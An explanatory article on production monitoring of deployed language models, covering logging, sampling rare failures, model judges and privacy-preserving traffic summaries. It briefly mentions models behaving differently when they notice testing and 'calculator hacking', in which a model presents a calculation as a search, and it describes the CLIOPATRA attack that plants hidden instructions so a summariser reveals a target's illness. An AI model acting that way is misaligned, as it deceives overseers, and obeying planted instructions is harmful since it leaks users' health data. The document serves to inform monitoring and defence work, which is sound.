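# Production monitoring as the working safety system for deployed language models: sampling, drift detection and escalation

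## What production monitoring is and why safety comes to depend on it

Production monitoring is the repeated measurement of a language model's inputs, outputs and effects while the model is in use. A system is "in production" once real users rely on it. For a chatbot, the measurement covers what people ask, what the model answers and, where anyone can observe it, what happens afterwards. Software does most of the collection and initial sorting, while people do much of the interpretation and make nearly all of the decisions.

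Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant on a model licensed from an AI company, and the assistant wrongly tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together. The software stores the exchange in a log. Nobody can read the whole log, so a program draws a sample, which happens to include this exchange. A model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's outputs, gives the answer a failing grade. The grade triggers a flag, an automated mark on a conversation or account that calls for closer review.

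The flag goes to the monitoring staff, who sample outputs, watch for changes and pass on anomalies. Dangerous answers are rare, and this low base rate (their share of all answers) limits what the staff can conclude from a single flag. They therefore compare this week's rate of dangerous answers with that of earlier weeks. They also rerun their reference prompts, a fixed set they use at intervals so that changes in the answers reveal changes in the system. Both comparisons point to the day a colleague edited the assistant's instructions. The fault is a regression, a drop in quality or safety that results from a change to the model, its instructions or the software around it. If nobody had edited anything, the staff would have suspected drift, a change over time in what users ask, in how the model answers or in what counts as a good answer. A new drug on the market could cause drift.

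The staff then escalate the case to people with more expertise or authority, here a pharmacist and an engineer. The engineer rolls back the faulty version, replacing it with the earlier one. Finally, the staff add the customer's question to the offline evaluation, a test that the chain runs on a fixed set of prompts before it releases a new version.

Real cases run less smoothly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly comic example from ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, but this did not look alarming, and the habit persisted. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff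 and users noticed a bigger rise. OpenAI then broke down its production traffic by the personality setting users had chosen and found that the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

That clue led OpenAI to a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it developed the same habit, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against it in Codex, its coding tool. The investigation also produced new tools for auditing model behaviour.

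The search began with complaints and one researcher's hunch, and about four months passed between the first count and the first fix. The goblin habit hurt nobody, but that delay would matter for a more harmful one.

### Who does what

In the pharmacy example, the AI company is the provider, which trains a model and offers it to others. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, which builds a product or service on a model, often one it did not train. Either may employ monitoring staff. Users supply the inputs and often give the first warning. Vinay (2025) writes in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that when cost-cutting lowers quality, users notice long before monitoring systems detect it, though the paper gives no measurement of the delay.

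No single party has all the information needed to monitor a deployed model. A company that deploys a provider's model knows its customers but cannot look inside the model, while the provider may serve thousands of products and have little idea what any one of them is for. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites earlier research showing that developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer gathers and shares that information. Practitioners at NIST's workshops were still asking who should do the monitoring and who could act on the findings. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no central party to monitor them, and one participant called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

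### What testing before release leaves open

Providers test their models before release, often at length, but these tests cannot catch every fault, partly because a model's answers vary. The same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next, and Vinay cites research in which outputs on multi-step reasoning tasks diverged by more than 20–30% between runs. A test that tries each prompt once will usually miss a fault that appears in one run out of a hundred, but over a million such requests that fault will appear about ten thousand times.

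Real use also differs from test prompts. Evaluators write prompts by hand, generate them or pick them because they are likely to cause trouble. These prompts are good for stress-testing, but they are a poor guide to how often a failure will occur in ordinary use, and they cover only failures that somebody thought to look for. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried a remedy at OpenAI, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and everything after it, and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders counted the misbehaviour in the new answers, and the researchers compared the resulting forecast with what happened after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

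Among misbehaviours whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked for GPT-5.4, however, it did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversation turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated software and the real software, which better engineering could reduce.

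OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its simulation method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also needs production data, both as input to the simulation and to check the forecast, so this improved form of pre-release testing depends on monitoring.

The software around the model also changes. A deployer may rewrite the model's instructions, a provider may ship an update, or an outside tool may change its format, and last month's test result then describes a system that is no longer in use. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during a single model's time in use than between models. They caution that edits to the model's instructions, among other adjustments, complicate that comparison. But such edits are also one reason a pre-release score can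 become outdated.

Some models also behave differently when they notice they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in deployment than it seems.

OpenAI ran into several of these limits in 2026 with a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited, monitored use inside the company revealed failures that its existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. This was the same process as in the pharmacy, carried out with staff before the public had access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

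### Strong and weak versions of the claim

If testing can miss this much, production monitoring is in practice the safety system, even where nobody designed it as one. A company may have set up its logs for debugging and its complaints desk for customer service, but they are also how it finds out about dangerous faults that got through testing.

The claim that safety depends on production monitoring has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, monitoring is one necessary layer because some serious failures would go unseen without it, but training, filters and limits on access may prevent just as much harm or more. In the strong version, users are safe mainly because somebody watches the model in use and acts on what they see.

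Providers describe their own practice in terms of the weak version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses the phrase "defense in depth" and lists monitoring with three other measures: alignment (getting the model to behave as intended), sandboxes that contain the model, and safeguards that block harmful actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits, on the grounds that each has limitations.

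A paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, supports something closer to the strong version. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight during use is an increasingly critical part of safety because developers cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave. The paper is about agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It also reports that many of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

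It will be hard to decide between the two versions from incident records. Failures that monitoring catches are recorded, but harmful answers that training prevented can't be counted, so the records are likely to overstate how much monitoring contributes. Timing weakens the case for monitoring, because although some monitors can stop an action before it takes effect, a reviewer who reads yesterday's conversations can only protect later users.

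### From server dashboards to model behaviour

Developers were monitoring released software long before language models. Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 developers were coming together around DevOps, a practice that builds automated checks into the whole process of delivering software. Conventional monitoring tracks things like response times, error rates and whether the service is up.

Checking that a system is available and returns valid responses can miss failures in machine learning. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes "silent failures", in which a system passes these checks and shows no error message while its accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse. Machine-learning operations (MLOps) added checks on incoming data and the quality of predictions. Firms now sell versions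 for language models and agents, called LLMOps and AgentOps. Agents need extra attention because they can reach a correct answer through unsafe steps, which a check of the final answer alone would miss.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that monitoring should extend beyond the company. They say governments should connect data on how people use AI with data on incidents and wider effects, as regulators in other industries do.

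### What NIST found

NIST published its report, AI 800-4, in March 2026. The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 invited outside experts and one with 157 participants. About 200 participants came from outside government. The staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. This work produced six categories of monitoring, which NIST acknowledges overlap in places. The examples in the table apply them to the invented pharmacy assistant.

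| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of correct answers about medicines, week by week |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether customers understand the advice |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract other people's prescriptions |
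| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether answers stay within pharmacy law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether patients' health improves |

Safety falls under several of these rows. The bad advice about two medicines is a failure of functionality, possibly a breach of the law, and a human-factors problem if the customer had no reason to doubt it. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

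The main finding was that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring, but best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to measure and what should happen after someone detects an anomaly. They also raised costs, incentives and a shortage of qualified staff. These findings record what practitioners think, so they cannot show how well any monitoring method works. The account of the sessions relies on notes because NIST did not record them, and the literature review stopped at June 2025.

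Later work suggests the description still holds. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, describes many monitoring techniques as new, with efficacy and limits that are poorly understood. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production. For generative AI, which includes language models, most of the evidence comes from vendors' claims and other material outside the academic literature.

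## Choosing which outputs to examine

Monitoring staff can review an answer only if the software has recorded it and a person or program has selected it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues noted in *Clio* (2024) that AI assistants were already receiving millions of messages a day, far more than any human team could analyse. How staff choose their sample therefore determines which failures they can find and whether they can tell how common those failures are.

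### What the log contains

A useful log entry for the pharmacy assistant would include the customer's prompt, the output, the instructions in force that day and the exact version of the model. If the assistant looked up the medicines in a database, the entry should also include both the request and the result of that tool call. Without the instructions and the model version, the staff could see that the advice was wrong but could not trace it to their colleague's edit.

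*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) lists versioned prompts and model identifiers among the minimum records for any application built on a language model. Providers sometimes update a model without giving it a new version name, so the model's answers may change while the deployer's records show no change.

Some systems fetch documents for the model to use. Naveed and colleagues point out that staff then need to assess the fetching and the writing separately, because a poor answer could come from a missing document, an irrelevant one or a misreading of the right one. For agents, the log should record the whole run, including any loops and needless tool calls before the final answer.

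These records are often scattered. For example, the model may run on the provider's servers while the database belongs to another firm. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the field's unsolved problems, and none of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review covers a complete production system.

### Traffic that staff cannot see

Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps neither prompts nor outputs after processing a request, so its staff have nothing to review. The one exception is images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires providers to report. Automated checks still run on this traffic, but until recently they assessed each interaction separately.

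That leaves a gap, because some misuse is visible only across many interactions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions stolen customer credentials and attacks spread over several sessions and accounts. To catch these, a provider has to store data long enough to compare interactions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* states that on June 9, 2026, the company began keeping the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors did not follow.

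OpenAI did not follow, and in August it previewed a system in which software looks for patterns across a customer's stored interactions and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of an alert. Anthropic then announced a similar option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud account, where Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of it and sends flags to the customer's staff. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. In the meantime, Anthropic has temporarily let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention.

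Both systems look for serious misuse without giving the provider's staff transcripts to read. The staff therefore cannot review a random sample of this traffic or notice by chance a fault that no detector covers. For example, a search for cyberattacks would not flag wrong advice about medicines, so the customer would have to find it.

Developers can see even less of how open-weight models are used, because they receive no logs when a company runs one on its own machines. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that demand for this kind of control is growing. A provider that insists on keeping data may therefore lose the ability to monitor some traffic at all.

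Workers' personal accounts create a different blind spot. If a pharmacist pastes a question about a patient into a private chatbot account, the pharmacy chain has no record of it. The provider has a record, but it looks like any other consumer conversation, so nobody there can tell that a patient's treatment depends on the answer.

No statistical method can make up for missing traffic. A failure rate measured on consumer conversations applies only to that traffic, and the rate at banks or hospitals could be higher or lower.

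### Random samples and rare failures

In a uniform random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the traffic it came from. If staff review 1,000 conversations and find failures in 20, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the volume of traffic. A random sample can also turn up failures that nobody thought to look for.

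Random sampling works badly for rare failures. If failures occur independently at a rate p, the probability that all n sampled answers are free of failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 samples contain no failure | Samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 300 |
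| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3,000,000 |

The calculator hacking that OpenAI's simulation underestimated occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversation turns. A random sample of 1,000 turns would have had about a 30% chance of including at least one case.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a sample contains no failures. Set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a sample of 1,000 answers contains no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. A service that gives a million answers a day could still produce up to about 3,000 bad ones daily.

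Larger samples cost more to review, but a model judge is much cheaper than human reviewers. Commey's rough figures from earlier studies are $1,000 or more per thousand outputs for human reviewers and $10 to $50 for a model judge. At those prices, 30,000 reviews would cost at least $30,000 with people and $300 to $1,500 with a model. These totals are for a reviewer that recognises every failure, and a judge that misses half of them would need twice as many samples.

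### Stratified and targeted samples

Staff can learn more from the same number of reviews if they know something about the traffic beforehand. In stratified sampling, they divide the traffic into groups, such as languages, products or model versions, and draw a set number of outputs from each. In the case of OpenAI's goblins, the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses, so a uniform sample of 1,000 would contain only about 25 of them. A stratified sample could take 200 from every personality setting and show differences between the settings clearly. To estimate the overall failure rate, staff multiply each group's failure rate by its share of traffic and add the results.

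The weakness is that staff have to choose the groups. If they divide traffic by language but a fault appears only in very long conversations, the faulty outputs will be spread thinly across every group.

Risk-targeted sampling concentrates on conversations that seem likely to contain problems. Before the 2024 US elections, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about US politics and voting, then examined them. They did the same for conversations in which Claude operated a computer, a new ability at the time. Targeting can greatly reduce the number of reviews needed to find a failure. If 5% of the conversations in a targeted sample contain one, about 60 reviews give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

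A targeted sample contains only the conversations that the filter flags. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a second model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was, using a random sample of Claude.ai traffic. The two broadly agreed across groups of similar conversations, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations would have seen few of those translations. Staff who use a filter therefore also need a random sample of the conversations it doesn't flag.

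### Recovering an overall rate from a targeted sample

A targeted sample exaggerates how common failures are, but staff can correct for this if they know each conversation's chance of selection. They weight each sampled conversation by the inverse of that chance, so one with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten, because on average nine others like it went unread. This method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, gives the right total on average because the weight cancels out the chance of selection.

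Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant holds a million conversations in a month and a filter flags 10,000 of them as risky. The staff review 1,000 of the flagged conversations and 1,000 of the rest.

| | Conversations | Reviewed | Weight | Dangerous answers found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1 | 990 |
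| All | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | | 51 | 1,490 |

The raw share of dangerous answers is 51 out of 2,000, or 2.6%, while the weighted estimate is 1,490 in a million, or about 0.15%. Based on the weighted estimate, the filter also appears to miss about two-thirds of the dangerous answers, which reviewers could not have learned from the flagged answers alone.

That second finding is based on a single conversation. If the staff had happened to miss it, they would have estimated a total of 500, and if they had found two, they would have estimated 2,480. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous answers in the unflagged traffic runs from about 25 to about 5,500. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible with 2,000 reviews, the staff should put only about 130 of them into the flagged pile and the other 1,870 into the rest. To collect as many dangerous answers as possible for the engineers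 to fix, they should instead put most of the reviews into the flagged pile. The staff have to choose between these goals before they draw the sample.

The weights also can't be calculated if reviewers pick cases by instinct or nobody records the selection probabilities. A conversation with no chance of selection, such as one under a zero-retention contract, gets no weight.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

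Staff must also decide what to count as one case. Sampling single messages is simple and suits faults visible in one answer, but the reviewer loses the context. It also over-represents long conversations, since a conversation with 100 messages is 100 times as likely to contribute a message as one with a single message.

A failure rate that seems acceptable per message can be too high per conversation. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and failures are independent, about one in 200 conversations with 50 answers will contain at least one dangerous answer.

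Failures within a conversation are seldom independent, because a model that has gone wrong once often continues in the same way. Reading 1,000 messages from 100 conversations therefore gives less information than reading one message from each of 1,000 conversations. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 messages give about as much information as 180 independent ones.

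Sampling whole conversations solves some of this and lets reviewers see a problem build up over several turns, but it still gives heavy users more weight than occasional ones. Anthropic based a study of Claude Code, its coding agent, on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, so some people must have contributed more sessions than others. To estimate what share of people have received a dangerous answer, staff need to sample accounts.

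Reviewing whole accounts also reveals behaviour that looks innocent one conversation at a time, but it intrudes more on privacy because the reviewer follows one person over weeks. It can still miss abuse coordinated across accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and a reviewer who drew one or two of the accounts at random would probably have passed them. The pattern emerged only when software grouped similar conversations from many accounts.

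### Summaries of traffic

Anthropic built Clio, the tool that found this network, to describe traffic without having staff read the conversations. Clio takes a sample of conversations and has a model note a few attributes of each, such as its topic. It then turns the topic descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups those that are close together. A model writes a title and summary for each group, or cluster, and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

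Clio protects privacy in several layers. Anthropic prompts the model to leave out private details when it describes a conversation or summarises a cluster. The software drops clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the size thresholds and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

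The thresholds must be removed because they hide small groups, and dangerous failures may form very small ones. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about 25 times. With a minimum cluster size of 50, it would not get its own cluster even if the software grouped every case together. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse.

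Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies with it. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warned them against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. A model required to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however minor. The summaries also tend to be exaggerated, so a correct answer without caveats may be described as "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. For counting, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories.

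Privacy makes these errors harder to correct. Anthropic acknowledges that because nobody can read the underlying conversations, a badly worded question can produce misleading categories that are hard to spot. The company removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected this had happened.

### How private the summaries are

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, which an attacker can interfere with. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical conversations mixed with real public ones. They assumed the attacker knew the target's age, gender and at least one symptom. The attacker planted conversations that resembled the target's, so that Clio would group them together. Hidden instructions in the planted conversations told the summarising model to reveal the target's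 illness. At best, the attack exposed the illness in 65% of the target conversations, and the attacker's confident guesses were almost always right.

Anthropic commissioned privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data from its 2026 studies, and they could not identify any user. The company considers planted conversations impractical because attackers would not know the sampling period in advance and would need enough of their conversations to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test this attack and that giving outside researchers access makes it more attractive. They accept that an attacker might need to plant millions of conversations, but they cite a claim that malicious actors already operate on that scale. The two sides disagree about whether the effort required makes the attack impractical,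 and a low sampling rate increases that effort.

Differential privacy's guarantee does not depend on the attacker's resources. A method is differentially private if adding or removing any one conversation barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation and any set of results E, the method M must satisfy Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy.

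*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a version of Clio built at Google, meets this standard. It adds random noise when it places the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, typically of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the summary. Because that model never receives the conversations, instructions hidden in them cannot make it reveal their contents. The summaries also omit any details that the keyword list doesn't cover.

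Google has since used Urania on real traffic. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini, Google's chatbot (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…*). No researcher saw an image or a prompt, and the team excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The published statistics used a total ε of at most 0.04. Leaving δ aside, one conversation could therefore change the probability of any result by no more than about 4%.

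Because that guarantee means one conversation can hardly affect the results, a single dangerous conversation can hardly show up in them, and better engineering will not change this. Newer methods try to recover detail about groups. *SHIP* (2026), which compares its own method with Urania and others, notes that most earlier work counts each attribute separately. Separate counts of topics and languages, for example, would not show that bad advice about medicines was concentrated in Spanish. Even a perfect breakdown would describe only groups, so staff would still need a transcript to work out what went wrong in a particular case.

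### Sampling rates that operators have disclosed

Operators have disclosed very few sampling rates, because they usually publish the size of a sample without the size of the traffic it came from. In 2025 Anthropic drew about a million Claude conversations from a seven-day period for a study of work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Each of its three outside studies in 2026 used about 250,000, and Google's image study drew its 2.1 million from a 90-day period. None of these publications gives the sample as a share of traffic. They describe research projects, so they do not show how much the companies read in routine safety monitoring.

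Not knowing the total number of conversations matters little for estimating a failure rate, because a random sample of a million is precise whether it came from ten million conversations or ten billion. It matters much more for the people affected, because the total determines what share of conversations the sample covers. If staff and software together examine 1% of conversations at random, they will miss about 99 of every 100 dangerous ones, even if they know the failure rate accurately.

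## Judging the sampled outputs

A sample is useful only once its outputs have been judged. Unlike most pre-release tests, production conversations have no answer key. The pharmacy's staff can check a claim about two medicines against a database of drug interactions, but they can't look up whether the assistant should have sent an anxious customer to a doctor, and they rarely learn what the customer did next. To approximate the right answer, they can use human reviewers, model judges or signals from users.

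| | Cost per 1,000 outputs | Speed | Typical errors | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | $1,000 or more | Days | Disagreement, shifting standards | Customers whose language or situation the reviewers do not know |
| Model judges | $10 to $50 | Hours | Consistent bias, faults the judge cannot recognise | Groups for whom nobody has compared the judge with people |
| User signals | Almost nothing to collect | Seconds for a rating, sometimes weeks for a complaint | Unrepresentative ratings, harms that users do not notice | The large majority who never react |

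The costs and times for human and model grading are Commey's rough figures.

### Human reviewers

Reviewers usually work from a rubric, a written list of what an answer must and must not do. Under the pharmacy's rubric, an answer might fail if it calls a dangerous drug combination safe, or gives a child's dose without asking the child's weight. Reviewers can also compare two answers and choose the better one, and Commey notes that people often agree more this way because the task is simpler. But the better of two answers may still be dangerous, so staff who want a failure rate need pass-or-fail grades.

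Agreement between reviewers can look better than it is when failures are rare. Suppose two pharmacists grade the same 1,000 answers and each fails 20 of them. They agree on 970 answers, but two people who each failed 2% at random would agree on about 961. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The pharmacists' kappa is about 0.23, and they agreed on a fail for only five answers.

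People agree much more on some tasks than on others. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, report a human kappa of 0.92 on one set of answer comparisons, but only 0.56 on a set of graded answers to technical questions. The best model judge scored 0.62 on the second set, higher than the human figure, but matching people's labels is weak evidence that a judge is right when people agree so little.

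Reviewers also revise their standards as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) describes a tool that helps people write grading criteria. It reports that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them decide on those criteria. Some criteria depended on the outputs people had seen. The paper calls this "criteria drift". A pharmacist might pass 50 answers that never mention alcohol, then read one in which the omission matters and start failing such answers. The failure rate would go up even though the assistant had not changed. To avoid this, staff can date each version of the rubric and regrade an old batch whenever they revise the rubric.

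Later work has tried to make the standard more precise. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) replaces a single safe-or-unsafe verdict with six criteria and finds that the consistency of model judges depends on the criterion and the type of harm. Narrower criteria make it easier to see where graders disagree, but someone still has to decide which criteria matter. Statistical methods generally assume that this decision has already been made. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) treat human labels as the truth and assume that reviewers either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure.

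### How accurate model judges are

A model judge receives the conversation and the rubric, often with a few graded examples, and returns a verdict that software can read. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) compared 37 models, each with five judge prompts, against human judgments. It concluded that model judges are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks.

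Recent models can come close to human consensus when judging outputs. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models go along with research misconduct, three people labelled about 1,000 responses. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority label on 90.8% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Agreement among people, and between people and models, was lowest for prompts classed as "covert". Claude failed to return a usable verdict on about 4.5% of the full set of 21,600 responses, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.5. If a monitoring system drops such cases, and they are more dangerous than average, it will underestimate the failure rate.

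A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the material. Yang and colleagues tested judges on four datasets, and the accuracy of the best judge on each ranged from 90% on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons to 68% on the technical answers. No judge was best on all four. When the team swapped the order of two answers, the verdict changed in 32% of cases for the weakest judge and in 12% to 15% for the strongest family in that test. Adding harmless padding to an answer exposed a similar bias towards length, which fell from 55% to about 13%. None of these judges was a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the exact rates may not carry over. In monitoring, a judge would usually grade one answer at a time, so order wouldn't matter, but length still can.

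Small choices in the judge's prompt can matter more than the choice of judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the share of "yes" verdicts among the examples in the judge's prompt. Examples skewed towards acceptance raised measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. Most production answers are acceptable, so staff who pick examples at random will mostly pick passes, which could make the judge too lenient. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over several sets.

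A new judge can also change the score even if the monitored model hasn't changed. Before switching, the pharmacy's staff should have the old and new judges grade the same batch of outputs.

### Correcting a judge's count

The share of answers that a judge flags is not the share that are bad. Two numbers link them. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it leaves unflagged. The flagged answers are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

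flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the pharmacy's judge flags 6% of answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The true rate of bad answers is then (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 3.9%. Of 10,000 answers, about 390 are bad. The judge flags 312 of those and misses 78. It also flags 288 good answers, so nearly half of its flags are wrong.

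For rare failures, the result depends mostly on specificity. If specificity were 95%, the same 6% would imply a true rate of 1.3%. At 99%, it would imply 6.3%. The staff therefore need to estimate both sensitivity and specificity from a set of human-labelled answers, with far more good answers than bad ones. If all the bad answers were flagged by an earlier filter, they may be the obvious failures, and the judge's sensitivity will look better than it is.

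Lee and colleagues provide confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from this labelled set. They also ask when correcting the judge's estimate is worthwhile, since the staff could estimate the failure rate directly from the same human labels. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

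The correction can also go wrong when the monitored model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, for judges grading answers to exam questions. With one judge on biology questions, it was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Dividing by a number that small magnifies any error. When Fiedler reused one model's calibration for both, a comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Staff who want to know whether an update made the assistant worse therefore need new human labels for the new version.

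### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a general method for science, and researchers have since applied it to model judges. It measures the judge's average error and subtracts it, without estimating sensitivity or specificity.

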